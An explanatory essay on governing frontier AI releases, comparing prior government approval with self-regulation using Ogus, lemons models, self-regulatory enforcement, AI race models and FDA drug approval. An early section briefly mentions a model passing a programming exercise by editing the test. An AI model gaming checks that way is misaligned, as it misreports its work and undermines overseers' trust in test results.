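# Prior government approval versus industry self-regulation for releasing advanced AI models

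## The information problem and four ways to regulate a release

Prior approval and self-regulation are two ways of governing the release of an advanced AI model, which happens when its developer makes it available to anyone outside the company. Under prior approval, the developer needs permission from a public authority before releasing the model. Under self-regulation, developers write and enforce the rules themselves. Governments have long experience with both, and with many mixtures of the two, in regulating medicines, aircraft, reactors and the professions, and much of the debate over AI is about which of these precedents fits. The debate mostly concerns frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability of their time. Laws identify these models by the computing power used to train them, the developer's revenue or test results.

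### What the developer knows and what others can see

By the day of release, a developer has evidence about its model that nobody outside the company has seen in full. Its staff have tried to make the model do dangerous things, such as planning a cyberattack, and know how far it got. They also know which safeguards testers broke, how long that took, and which weaknesses engineers had fixed by launch. They may have noticed odd behaviour in training, such as the model passing a programming exercise by editing the test. They also know how thoroughly they tested. A clean result after two days of testing looks much like one after two months, and only the people who did the work can tell an outsider how long they spent.

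Users see a model's interface, its price and whatever the developer has chosen to publish. Bystanders see less. If a criminal uses a model to write a scam message, the victim will probably never learn that a model was involved, let alone which one. Officials can read the published material and question the model like anyone else, but unless the developer gives them access, they cannot test a version without safeguards or see the results that the developer left out.

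Economists call this situation information asymmetry, in which one party to a decision knows something material that the other does not know and cannot easily find out. A well-funded laboratory with enough staff, computing power and access to the model could repeat much of a developer's testing, but a school deciding whether to let its pupils use a chatbot could not.

Developers may not know how dangerous their models are either. In 2023 a course at MIT asked students without scientific training to find out whether chatbots could help them cause a pandemic, and within an hour the chatbots had suggested four candidate pathogens. Guha, Lawrence and other Stanford lawyers and computer scientists replied in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, an essay from about the same time, that browsing Wikipedia gave substantially similar pointers and that the added risk from the chatbots was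 still unclear. Their comparison does not apply to the much stronger models that followed, but it illustrates a problem distinct from information asymmetry. A duty to disclose can give regulators what developers already know, but only a duty to test will help when nobody has measured the danger.

### Why long use may not reveal quality

Buyers can judge the quality of most goods either before or after buying them. Dulleck's *The Economics of Credence Goods* gives the usual classification: everybody knows what petrol is like, shoppers can judge clothes by inspecting them, and drinkers find out about a wine by drinking it. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may not be able to judge even afterwards. Car repair is the standard example, because a driver whose car runs again cannot tell whether the mechanic replaced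 a working part.

An AI model is partly like the wine, because a user can usually find out in an afternoon whether it translates decently or writes code that runs. Its dangerous properties are more like the car repair, because they are rare or appear only under particular conditions. Suppose a model gives a wrong drug dose once in 10,000 medical answers. Someone who asks it twenty such questions a day will get a wrong dose about once in 500 days, and may not recognise it. A developer who runs a million test questions will see the error about a hundred times. Safeguards are even harder to judge from ordinary use, because an honest user never tries to get past them.

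Buyers will not pay extra for safety if they cannot tell which products are safer. This is the starting point of the "lemons" model, in which poor goods drive out good ones.

### Uninformed users and third-party harm

*Regulatory Institutions and Structures* (Ogus 2001) lists asymmetric information and externalities as separate reasons for government to intervene. The asymmetry is between a supplier and its customers. An externality, or third-party harm, falls on people who neither made nor chose to use the product, and the price does not reflect it. A remedy for one problem may do nothing for the other, though the two are easily confused when people discuss a model's "risks".

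Suppose a small firm gains $100 a month from an AI agent, after paying for the subscription. The agent's mistakes will cost the firm an average of $20 a month, which the firm doesn't know, and will cost strangers $150. If the developer has to disclose everything, the firm learns about the $20 but keeps using the agent, because it still comes out $80 ahead and other people bear the $150 loss. Leaving aside the developer's profit, the agent causes a net loss of $70 a month even though the user knows every relevant fact. Disclosure may even do damage when a user is malicious, because a public list of models with weak safeguards helps that user find one to misuse.

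Information can still reduce third-party harm if it reaches someone other than the user. A hospital that learns what an upcoming model can do to old software has time to patch its systems, and a regulator who learns the same thing can intervene. This works only when the recipient has a reason and the means to act. Ogus writes that disclosure has limited potential because not everyone a product affects will receive the information and be able to adapt to it.

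Ogus accepts that private law should arguably come first where it works, since it lets injured people sue over their own grievances. But he notes that people sue when they expect to gain more than the case will cost them, so nobody sues over a harm that causes many people a small loss each. Complex technology also makes evidence and causation harder to establish. Causation is especially hard to prove for a claimant who cannot tell that a model played any part.

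### Three instruments

Ogus's textbook *Regulation* compares several legal instruments for problems of this kind. It covers the three that matter most for releases in order of increasing intervention: information regulation, standards and prior approval. In Ogus's account, the goal of all three is to reduce harm only until a little more safety would cost as much as the harm it prevented, counting the costs of running the regime.

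Information regulation obliges a supplier to disclose facts, or forbids false claims. For example, an allergen list on a packet of biscuits lets people with a nut allergy avoid them while others can still buy them. The method's main advantage is that people can choose the mixture of safety and price they want, and officials need not work out how much safety is right. It works less well when the facts are too complicated to summarise, or when people misjudge them. Ogus cites evidence that people overestimate the risk of unlikely events and underestimate the risk of more likely ones. Where a buyer's mistake could kill, he thinks it may be cheaper to make the supplier change the product.

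A quality standard sets a minimum that a product must meet but lets the firm sell it without prior approval. A toy maker, for example, can sell a doll without asking a regulator, but commits an offence if the doll's eyes come off in a toddler's mouth. A performance standard fixes the result, for instance that an AI model must refuse nearly all of a set of requests for help with weapons. A specification standard fixes the method, for instance that the developer must remove certain biology papers from the training data. Specifications are easier to enforce because the inspector only has to confirm that the firm took the required step. But they go out of date quickly and discourage firms from finding better methods. Ogus considers the case for them weak unless the rule-maker knows the technology better than the firms do, or the firms are so alike that innovation would bring little. Neither condition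 seems to hold for frontier AI. That favours performance standards, though their value depends on how well the test measures the required result.

Prior approval forbids an activity until an authority permits it. A learner, for example, may not drive alone until she has passed a test, however well she already drives. The authority must examine every applicant, good applicants wait along with bad ones, and established firms may use licences to keep out newcomers. The benefits must therefore be very large to justify prior approval, and Ogus, following the economist Steven Shavell, names two situations in which they might be. The first is when an activity could cause a catastrophe, such as a nuclear accident, and preventing it is better than threatening to punish someone afterwards. The second is when quality has too many aspects to capture in an enforceable standard, so someone has to judge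 each case.

The risk of catastrophe and the complexity of the technology are both arguments for requiring approval of frontier models, but neither is settled. The probabilities of catastrophe are disputed. Complexity can also be an argument against approval, because if nobody can write down what a safe model is, an official deciding whether to refuse one has little to go on except the developer's own evidence. Guha and colleagues, who examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as proposals for American law, raise a similar objection to licensing and worry that it would protect the largest companies. They prefer measures that address the information gap, such as reports of adverse events and public oversight of outside auditors. They also warn that the categories overlap in practice. For example, a register of models is a form of disclosure if officials must accept every entry,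 but is close to a licence if they may turn one down.

Ogus also considers taxing a firm by the amount of damage it does to others, which would put the $150 from the earlier example into the firm's accounts. An agency needs a reasonable estimate of the damage to set such a tax, and it is hard to see where it would get one for a new model.

### Who makes the rules

Self-regulation refers to who writes a rule, not how strict the rule is. In its usual legal form, according to Ogus (1997) in *Self-Regulation*, the state delegates law-making powers to a body whose members wholly or mainly represent the regulated firms or individuals. Self-regulation can also arise without the state, as when advertisers and their agencies write a code of practice because the public would otherwise stop believing advertisements. There are everyday examples of every combination of strictness and rule-maker.

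| | A public authority decides | The trade or profession decides |
|---|---|---|
| Information regulation | Allergen lists on food | Advertisers' code against misleading claims |
| Quality standard | Safety rules for toys | Lawyers' association's rules of conduct |
| Prior approval | Driving licence | Professional body's control over who may practise |

So self-regulation can be strict. A professional body that decides who may practise is exercising prior approval, and Ogus treats this as the most obvious opportunity for abuse, since members can raise their own incomes by admitting fewer competitors. Some government regulation, by contrast, requires only a label.

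Many arrangements fall between regulation by a ministry and regulation by a trade association. *Comparing Regulatory Systems* (Ogus, 2002) distinguishes a department under a minister, a semi-autonomous agency over which the government keeps some control, an independent agency of experts, and a body that draws many of its members from the regulated trade. Even the last may have public representatives on its board or a superior agency to which people can appeal. Supervised self-regulation matters most for AI. Under this arrangement, a statute sets up the scheme, and a public agency approves the rules and can overrule the body that wrote them. The rules also vary in force. Some are duties that a court will enforce, some are norms whose breach leads to ostracism, and some are standards that a firm may ignore without penalty.

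The case for letting an industry write its own rules rests on what its members know. They understand the technology, so they can write and interpret standards at less expense than an agency that must first learn it, and they can amend them faster. Ogus (2009), in *Regulation Revisited*, recalls that fast-changing technology pushed British safety and environmental regulation towards this approach, because at least some of industry was likely to know better than government how to control the risks. Over the same decades, by contrast, finance and the professions moved from informal rule by insiders towards more public control, as people came to doubt that the insiders had any right to govern. Both shifts led to forms of shared regulation.

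The objection to self-regulation is that the firms that know most about a model also profit most from releasing it. Regulators can come to serve the firms they oversee, which economists call capture, and Ogus quotes the economist John Kay's remark that under self-regulation capture "is there from the outset". The problem is worse when third parties are harmed, because an industry association has some reason to protect customers, whose trust it needs, but much less reason to protect strangers. Ogus thinks self-regulation may suit cases such as workplace safety, where the people who create a risk can bargain easily with the people who bear it, though he notes that others have reservations. The people a frontier model might injure cannot easily bargain with its developer, because they do not know that they are the ones at risk.

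### Forms of release, and whether anyone can undo them

Developers release models in three main ways. They may give a few selected partners access under contract. They may sell a service in which customers send requests over the internet to a model that stays on computers the developer controls or rents. Or they may publish the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training produced, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy.

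A developer that releases a model only to partners or through a paid service can later suspend an account, add a filter overnight or switch the model off. Switching it off can keep the harm from growing, though it does not undo what users have already done with the model, and paying customers who have built products on it will object. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot recall them as a car maker recalls a faulty car. Nobody keeps a register of who has copied the file, and a person who wants the model for a bad purpose will not delete it on request and can retrain it to remove the safeguards.

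An authority that enforces a standard after release can still limit the damage from a hosted service, but nobody can change the outcome once weights are published. A check before release, such as the US government's review of AI models in 2026, is therefore more useful where release is irreversible. However, publishing weights also shrinks the information gap, because independent researchers can examine the model without the developer's permission. It allows the most thorough outside inspection, but only after the release can no longer be reversed. A developer can reduce this problem by releasing the model first to partners and then as a public service, and by publishing weights, if at all, only after seeing how people use it.

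### Four questions for any regime

The same four questions apply to a government licence, a disclosure law and a trade association's code.

1. Who holds the information about risk? At the start it is nearly always the maker, so the interesting part is how much of it the maker must hand over, and to whom.
2. Who checks it? An agency's own scientists may do so, or an independent verifier, meaning an outside body that tests the developer's claims or models against a standard. It makes a difference who pays the verifier. Sometimes nobody checks.
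3. Who can stop a release? Much depends on what happens if the authority stays silent: under some rules the product then goes on sale, and under others it waits.
4. What happens to a firm that breaks the rules? It may face prosecution, a fine, expulsion from an association or a bad week in the newspapers. Any of these deters only if it outweighs what the firm gains by releasing early.

A learner driver knows best how she drives. An examiner checks her driving during a test, the licensing authority can refuse her a licence, and a court can punish her if she drives without one. Under a typical advertising code, the advertiser knows whether its claim is true, and the trade body investigates after someone complains. By then the advertisement has usually run, and the penalty may be no more than a published ruling against it.

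## What economic models say about licences, disclosure and self-regulation

Economists have modelled each of the main ways to regulate a release, and one numerical example can show how several of the models work. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) provides the example, which is rescaled here. Suppose 1,000 sellers each have one product, and quality q is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A seller values its product at q thousand dollars and a buyer values it at 1.5q thousand, so every sale makes somebody better off. If buyers could see quality, all 1,000 products would sell, for a total gain of $250,000.

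### Hidden quality

Now suppose that only the sellers can see quality. Buyers cannot tell the products apart, so every product has the same price p, and only sellers who value their product at less than p will sell. The average quality on offer is p/2, which is worth 0.75p to a buyer, so nothing sells at any price up to $1,000. At $600, for example, the average product is worth only $450 to a buyer. If the price drops to $450, the owners of the better products withdraw and the average falls again. Above $1,000 every seller is willing, but the average product is worth only $750 to a buyer, so nothing sells at those prices either.

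Akerlof used the same reasoning to explain why older Americans struggled to buy medical insurance. Higher premiums drove away the healthier customers, and those who stayed cost more to insure. In a 1956 survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, against 31% of those over 65. He also listed private remedies, such as guarantees, which move the risk to the seller, and brand names, which let a disappointed customer retaliate by buying elsewhere. Both depend on the customer noticing that something went wrong.

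The used-car story fits AI badly in one respect, because the owner of a good car can keep driving it instead of selling, while a developer with a safe model has no reason to keep it off the market. Hidden quality is more likely to affect what developers build than whether they release it. Akerlof points out that when buyers judge by the average, the reward for good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group, so each seller has a reason to supply lower quality. A developer that spent an extra month on testing would improve the reputation of AI models in general but collect only part of the benefit.

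### A minimum standard

Suppose an inspector keeps every product with quality below s off the market. The products for sale then range in quality from s to p, so their average quality is (s + p)/2 and a buyer values them at 0.75(s + p). That covers the price if p is at most 3s. With a floor of 0.2, the price can reach $600, and products with quality between 0.2 and 0.6 sell. With a floor of 1/3, the price can reach $1,000, and every product above the floor sells. The gain is then $222,000 out of a possible $250,000. Banning a third of the products loses only $28,000 of the gain because they are the worst third.

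Suppose that each product sold also harms third parties by 0.5(1 − q), so that the worst product does $500 of damage and the best does none. A sale then benefits society only if the gain of 0.5q is at least as large as the harm. This is true when q is 1/2 or more, so the floor must rise from 1/3 to 1/2.

| | Products sold | Gain to buyers and sellers | Harm to strangers | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
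| Quality hidden, no floor | None | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Quality visible, no floor | All | $250,000 | $250,000 | $0 |
| Quality hidden, floor of 1/3 | 1/3 and above | $222,000 | $111,000 | $111,000 |
| Quality hidden, floor of 1/2 | 1/2 and above | $187,500 | $62,500 | $125,000 |

Perfect information restores the whole market, but in this case the harm cancels the entire gain. Raising the floor from 1/3 to 1/2 benefits society, but buyers and sellers together lose about $35,000, and neither group has any reason to ask for it.

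The example also assumes that products which are better for buyers are safer for everyone else. This may be false for AI. A model that is very good at finding flaws in software is more useful to a security team, but a criminal can also do more damage with it. If harm rises with q, a minimum q removes the least harmful products. The standard would then have to measure danger directly, for instance by how often testers get past the safeguards.

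### Standards set by the profession

Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing*, showed that quality generally falls in markets where buyers cannot observe it, and that a minimum standard makes society better off in a number of cases, though it does not usually give the best possible result. According to a summary on the blog Healthcare Economist, a standard is more likely to help when good quality is cheap to provide. Leland also conceded, according to the same summary, that certification would probably be better still, since it identifies the products that passed without banning the rest. That advantage disappears when the harm falls on people other than the buyer, because the buyer may willingly choose the uncertified product.

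Leland also found that a profession setting its own standard is likely to set it too high. The example shows why if the keenest buyer now values a product at 2.5 times its quality and the thousandth buyer at exactly its quality, with the others evenly in between. Leaving aside harm to strangers, the best floor is still 1/3, and 667 products sell at $1,000 each. But the sellers as a group would choose a floor of about 0.58, and only 423 products would sell, at about $1,470 each. The sellers' total gain would rise from $222,000 to $289,000, while the buyers' gain would fall from $222,000 to $106,000. The price would rise partly because average quality is higher and partly because fewer products are for sale.

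A high standard of this sort might incidentally protect third parties, but the members would choose it to limit supply. For AI, the prediction depends on members gaining more from excluding competitors than they lose by meeting the standard themselves. If the main developers all want to release quickly, they may prefer a low standard.

Other economists doubt that the lemons problem justifies standards at all. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed with Leland that the problem is widespread, but found that the case for licensing depends on suppliers' opportunity costs, or what they give up to sell. If those costs are decreasing, quality is not generally too low and licensing is not always desirable. It is unclear which pattern fits AI developers, who can serve one more customer with a safe model about as cheaply as with a dangerous one.

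The economist Jonathan Berk argues that when a market contains charlatans, the price falls to reflect the risk, and a standard that forces them out reduces competition and raises prices. He and his co-author found that even informing consumers about practitioners' quality could hurt them, according to a summary for general readers by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018). This is a useful warning about harm to customers, but it doesn't extend to harm to other people, which the price does not reflect.

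### Voluntary disclosure

Compulsory disclosure may seem unnecessary, because good sellers want buyers to know that they are good. The original example, with 1,000 products and no floor, shows why if we add the assumption that any seller can prove its quality for free. If buyers took sellers who disclosed nothing to be average, they would pay them $750, so every seller with quality above 0.5 could get more by proving it. Once those sellers disclose, the rest average only 0.25 and buyers will pay them $375, so everyone above 0.25 discloses too. The cut-off keeps halving until only the worst seller has nothing to gain from disclosure. Lecture notes from MIT call this the "Full Disclosure Principle" and describe it as roughly the inverse of the lemons principle.

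The argument fails if proof is expensive. A sale creates a gain of 0.5q, so if proof costs $100, no seller with quality below 0.2 will pay for it. Proof of a model's safety may cost far more than that, and outsiders may be unable to check it. Some evidence, such as a full account of how testers broke a safeguard, is also dangerous to publish.

For disclosure to work, sellers must also know the quality of their own products. A developer that never ran a test can truthfully say that it has no bad results, and buyers cannot distinguish it from one that is hiding bad results. If a law penalises bad results but not missing tests, developers have a reason not to test.

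For AI, however, the weakest assumption is probably that people who notice a developer's silence can respond by paying less. People who aren't customers can't do this, so a developer loses no sales by keeping quiet about the harm its model might do to them, unless its customers care on their behalf. This is an argument for compulsory disclosure, which the European Union and some US states have introduced.

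### Enforcement by a self-regulatory body

A profession can write a demanding rule and then rarely check whether its members obey it. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models the choice of how strictly to enforce rules. In the model, customers hire agents, such as stockbrokers, who may defraud them. A self-regulatory body acts in the interest of its members, the agents, and decides how often to investigate and what penalties to impose. The agents then compete for customers. The result is that the body investigates less often than the customers would choose, and its control over enforcement gives the agents market power even though they compete with one another.

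A simplified example shows how brokers can benefit from lax enforcement by their own industry body. Suppose a broker could steal $100 from a client, but would lose both the $100 and the fee if the body investigated. If the body investigates half of all accounts, a broker who steals is equally likely to end up with $100 plus the fee or with nothing. On average, theft then earns more than honesty if the fee is below $100. If the body investigates 80% of accounts, that threshold falls to $25. Clients who understand this will avoid any broker who charges less than the threshold, so competition cannot push fees below it. Brokers therefore prefer the 50% rate, which keeps their fees higher, while clients would prefer 80%.

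Suppose the government will step in if the body investigates fewer than 60% of accounts. The body moves to 60%, and the honest fee falls to about $67. This matches the paper's general result that the threat of government enforcement makes the body enforce just enough to keep the government out. The threat can work even if the government investigates less efficiently than the profession. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* reports a laboratory experiment in which the theory's predictions held for carefully chosen parameters. That supports the theory's account of incentives, though laboratory subjects do not have to work out what a real regulator will do.

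Self-regulation can also weaken a check that customers already have. A later model by DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (2007), compares investigations with reputational penalties. An investigation is more precise, because it leads to punishment only if the agent cheated. But the threat of investigation by a professional body can displace reputational penalties, leaving agents better off and customers worse off.

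Gehrig and Jost (1995) make a more favourable case for self-regulation in *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation*. They found that suppliers may want to set and enforce standards for goods whose quality customers discover by using them. Their incentive is stronger when the group has fewer members and when monitoring costs less. Frontier AI has few developers, but monitoring them is expensive. More importantly, users do not discover the rarest dangers through use, so it may be a long time before the group's reputation suffers.

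How well DeMarzo et al.'s result applies to AI depends mainly on whether the government's threat to step in is believable. An agency that cannot test a frontier model, or cannot see how carefully an industry body tests one, will not know when to step in, so the industry body has little intervention to pre-empt. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes licensing private certifiers, and the government would face the same difficulty in supervising them.

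### Testing, approval and liability

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023, revised January 2024) presents a model built specifically for AI releases. A developer first decides how novel to make its algorithm. More novelty benefits users but makes the harm to everyone harder to predict. In the first period, the developer either releases the algorithm to the whole population or tests it on a small group, and either way it learns exactly how harmful the algorithm is. In the second period, it sells the algorithm to everyone or withdraws it. The developer suffers the same harm as any single household and considers only its own share. With 99 households, it would tolerate 100 times as much harm as a regulator who counted the harm to everyone, including the developer.

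Approval alone falls short because the regulator sees the algorithm only after the developer has chosen how novel to make it. The regulator can refuse an algorithm that does more harm than good, but approved algorithms still do some harm. The developer ignores that harm, so it aims for too much novelty. Compulsory testing alone fails because a developer that learns its algorithm harms other people may release it anyway.

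Liability for all the damage would solve both problems, because the developer would then pay for the harm to others. In practice a company cannot pay more than it has, so Guerreiro and his co-authors also considered a cap equal to the revenue from sales in each period. The cap makes no difference in the second period, because a developer that knows the damage will use up all its revenue has no reason to sell. It does matter in the first period, when the damage is still uncertain. Suppose there is a 1% chance of $10 billion in damage and the developer's revenue is $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million, but the developer's expected bill is only $10 million, so it may skip a test that it ought to run.

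Compulsory testing means the developer no longer chooses whether to test, and capped liability gives the developer the right incentive after the test. The combination produces the best outcome whenever testing is worthwhile, without requiring approval. However, it delays algorithms that were safe enough to release immediately.

The May 2026 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) changes the model and reaches a different conclusion. It leaves out the choice of novelty, lets some uncertainty remain after a test, and assumes that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society. An optimistic developer expects to pay little in damages, so liability does not restrain it enough. A tax charged in advance could correct for the optimism, but the regulator cannot observe what a developer believes, and a developer asked to report its beliefs would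 feign pessimism to get a lower tax. When uncertainty is high, the best policy in this version is to require a test on a limited number of users, after which the regulator decides whether to allow a wider release. If nobody can reverse a release, the regulator has to approve or forbid it based on the harm expected beforehand. The paper cites Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a case of a developer running such a test voluntarily.

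Neither version settles whether approval or liability is better. Approval fell short in the first version because developers chose how much risk to build in, a choice the second version leaves out. Liability worked in the first version because everyone agreed about the odds. Real developers choose what to build and may also be too optimistic, so a regulator would presumably need a mix of approval and liability. According to the paper, liability does well when developers know much more than regulators and the two largely agree about the risks, while approval becomes more attractive when they disagree or when damage is hard to trace.

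The results also depend on whose beliefs are used to measure welfare. The 2026 version uses the regulator's, so a developer who disagrees is wrong by assumption, but for AI, who is right is the point in dispute. The value of the test is also doubtful, since a trial with a few thousand users could easily miss the rarest failures.

### Commitments during a race

Guerreiro and his co-authors study a single developer, with no rival that might release first. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking AI firms would hold back without government intervention. Each firm can advance at any speed from zero to a maximum and change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of safety research, rises at a fixed rate below that maximum. There is no risk while both firms stay at or below the threshold, but once either firm passes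 it, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. A firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows, but both earn more if they advance together.

When the risk is low, the firms race. They cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown as an equilibrium (a situation in which neither gains by changing its own plan), at least when each firm's plan depends only on current capabilities and safety. When the risk is high, slowing down together is an equilibrium and always racing no longer is. In between, either outcome is possible, and the result depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

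In a simple case of their model, profits grow by 10% a year when both firms advance at full speed, safety advances half as fast, and the risk of disaster is constant whenever the firms are ahead of safety. Staying level with safety then reduces annual profit growth from 10% to 5%. The firms are jointly better off slowing down only if racing carries a risk of disaster above 5% a year. The model counts only lost profits, so society might want them to slow down for a much smaller risk.

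The firms restrain themselves because the disaster would ruin them both, and this assumption matters most when applying the result to AI. If an AI model helps criminals defraud strangers while its developer stays in business, the firms have no comparable reason to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took losses to society into account.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case in which a rival can observe a firm's internal progress only after a delay. A longer delay lets the firm build a bigger lead before the rival can respond, which makes breaking an informal agreement more attractive. Disclosure between competitors, or to someone who can warn them, could therefore help sustain a commitment even if no customer read it.

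*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants based their choices partly on their opponent's last move, and that those who were losing were more inclined to choose unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a two-player game of this type. A safe choice adds 1 unit of progress and an unsafe one adds 1.5, but repeated unsafe choices raise the chance that a company loses everything it has earned. The company bears that risk itself, whereas real developers can pass some of it to other people, which should make the unsafe choice more tempting than it was in the game.

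In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much a promise by one developer would achieve. In the model, three laboratories decide how much computing power to devote to making their models more capable. A laboratory that develops more capable models earlier has a better chance of winning the commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one laboratory would destroy the value of all three. Gan considers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the laboratories race, this period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit would extend it to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4%.

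Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed, so these figures are not forecasts. The comparison between policies is more informative. If one laboratory adopts the limit alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls by less than it would under a rule binding everyone. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so in the model each laboratory gains as much from going faster as it did before. Audits could still reduce the risk by increasing safety work, but even if every laboratory had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, the chance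 of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

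## Drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration

When harm is very uncertain, Guerreiro and his co-authors recommend testing an AI model on a limited number of users before a regulator decides whether to allow a wider release. American drug makers have worked under a similar rule for decades. They must test a new medicine on people in stages and then get permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked Congress for an "FDA-like regulatory regime" for AI. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines this and several similar proposals.

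### How the burden of proof moved to the maker

A 1906 law let federal officials inspect drugs already on sale and remove bad ones, but they could not block a drug before it went on sale, except for vaccines and similar products. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and sold it as a syrup, killing more than 100 people. No law had required the company to check whether the syrup was toxic.

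Congress responded in 1938 by requiring makers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The FDA had at most 180 days to refuse, and if it did nothing, the drug could go on sale. Makers did not have to show that the drug worked.

A Senate inquiry that began in 1959 under Estes Kefauver examined this second gap because companies were charging high prices for new drugs of doubtful value. According to *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973), Congress would probably not have acted if the drug thalidomide had not caused birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the existing law, but some American doctors had received it for experimental use, which the government barely regulated. The 1962 amendments required makers to prove that a drug did what they claimed, removed the 180-day limit, and let the FDA change or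 stop tests on people.

A company could therefore have sold an untested headache pill in 1930. In 1950 it would have needed evidence that the pill was safe. In 1970 it would also have needed evidence that the pill relieved headaches, and it would have had to wait for the FDA's decision before selling the pill.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first studies a compound in the laboratory and in animals. It then sends the FDA the results and a plan for human tests, which may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. The company cannot sell the drug until the FDA explicitly approves it.

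The human tests usually have three phases. In Phase I, a few dozen people, most of them healthy, take the drug so that researchers can look for toxic effects and find a tolerable dose. In Phase II, up to several hundred patients with the disease take it. Phase III may involve thousands of patients, and researchers typically assign them at random to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment. In advance, the researchers choose an endpoint, the outcome they will use to judge whether the drug worked, such as the number of heart attacks within two years.

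The company then submits its trial results and manufacturing data. The FDA's own doctors, statisticians and chemists review them, whereas aviation regulators delegate many checks to the manufacturer's staff. Company fees pay for much of this review. The agency can approve the drug or list the problems that prevent approval. It also approves the label, which sets out the drug's uses, doses and warnings. The company may advertise the drug only for the uses on the label. A company that sells an unapproved drug risks seizure of its stock and criminal prosecution.

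The FDA continues to supervise drugs after approval because trials miss rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 5,000, a trial of 3,000 people has only a 45% chance of producing a case, while a million patients would produce about 200. Companies must therefore report suspected side effects, and the FDA can ask for more trials, change the label or withdraw the drug. This follow-up is weaker than the review before sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research.

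Even a common harm can escape notice. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and millions of people took it. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on another painkiller, but the maker, Merck, argued that the other drug protected the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after a trial testing whether it prevented bowel polyps in about 2,600 people. In that trial, 46 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on a placebo, and the difference appeared only after about 18 months. Heart attacks are common among older people, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to suspect a painkiller, and detecting the harm required comparing patients who took Vioxx with patients who did not.

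### How a veto creates evidence

Carpenter and Ezell define "approval regulation" as compulsory testing combined with a veto that depends on the results. The veto can give a company a reason to run a trial it would otherwise skip. Suppose a company thinks its drug has a 70% chance of working and expects to earn $500 million by selling it. A trial that would settle whether the drug works costs $50 million, and doctors cannot tell from experience. If the company is free to sell the drug untested, it earns $500 million without the trial and an average of $300 million with it, because the trial costs $50 million and has a 30% chance of ending sales, so the company skips it. If the FDA refuses untested drugs, the company must choose between an average of $300 million and nothing, so it runs the trial and everyone learns whether the drug works.

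The veto also makes it easier for the FDA to insist on particular testing methods, because a company needs the agency to accept its results. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable firm wants to keep the agency's trust for its next application. AI developers also depend heavily on their next model, which suggests that a regulator with a veto would have similar influence over them.

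But if the company thinks the drug has only an 8% chance of working, its expected earnings are $40 million, less than the trial costs. It abandons the drug, and nobody finds out whether it would have worked.

### The two errors

A regulator can err by approving a harmful product or by delaying or blocking a good one. More testing reduces the first error but tends to increase the second, because patients wait longer and companies abandon some drugs that would have helped.

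The harm from delaying a useful drug is much harder to see than the harm from approving a dangerous one. Families of people injured by a drug can name the drug, and may testify before a congressional committee. If a year's delay to a heart drug causes 5,000 deaths, doctors will record the cause as heart disease, and the families will not know that a drug could have helped. Officials can expect public blame for approving a dangerous drug, but usually not for asking for another study. This gives them a reason to be too cautious, though it does not show that they are. To measure the harm caused by caution, researchers have to estimate what would have happened under different rules.

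### New drugs after 1962

Peltzman made the best-known attempt to measure the 1962 amendments' effect on new drugs. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs built on a formula not previously sold) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to relate the number of new drugs to the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. His equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole decline to the amendments. A comparison with Britain also suggested that the amendments had reduced the number of new drugs. America introduced 1.13 times as many as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

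Fewer new drugs could still be good for patients if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had fooled doctors before 1962, demand for each new drug should have fallen as they gained experience with it. It hardly fell, and he estimated the waste at $0.4 million in the first year after a drug's introduction, compared with benefits of $43 million. He also looked at which drugs expert committees had accepted for state welfare programmes to pay for. If the FDA was weeding out useless drugs, the committees should have accepted a larger share of the later ones. Instead, the share fell from 31% of drugs from 1946–62 to 27% of those from 1964–70 in Illinois, and from 43% to 29% in California.

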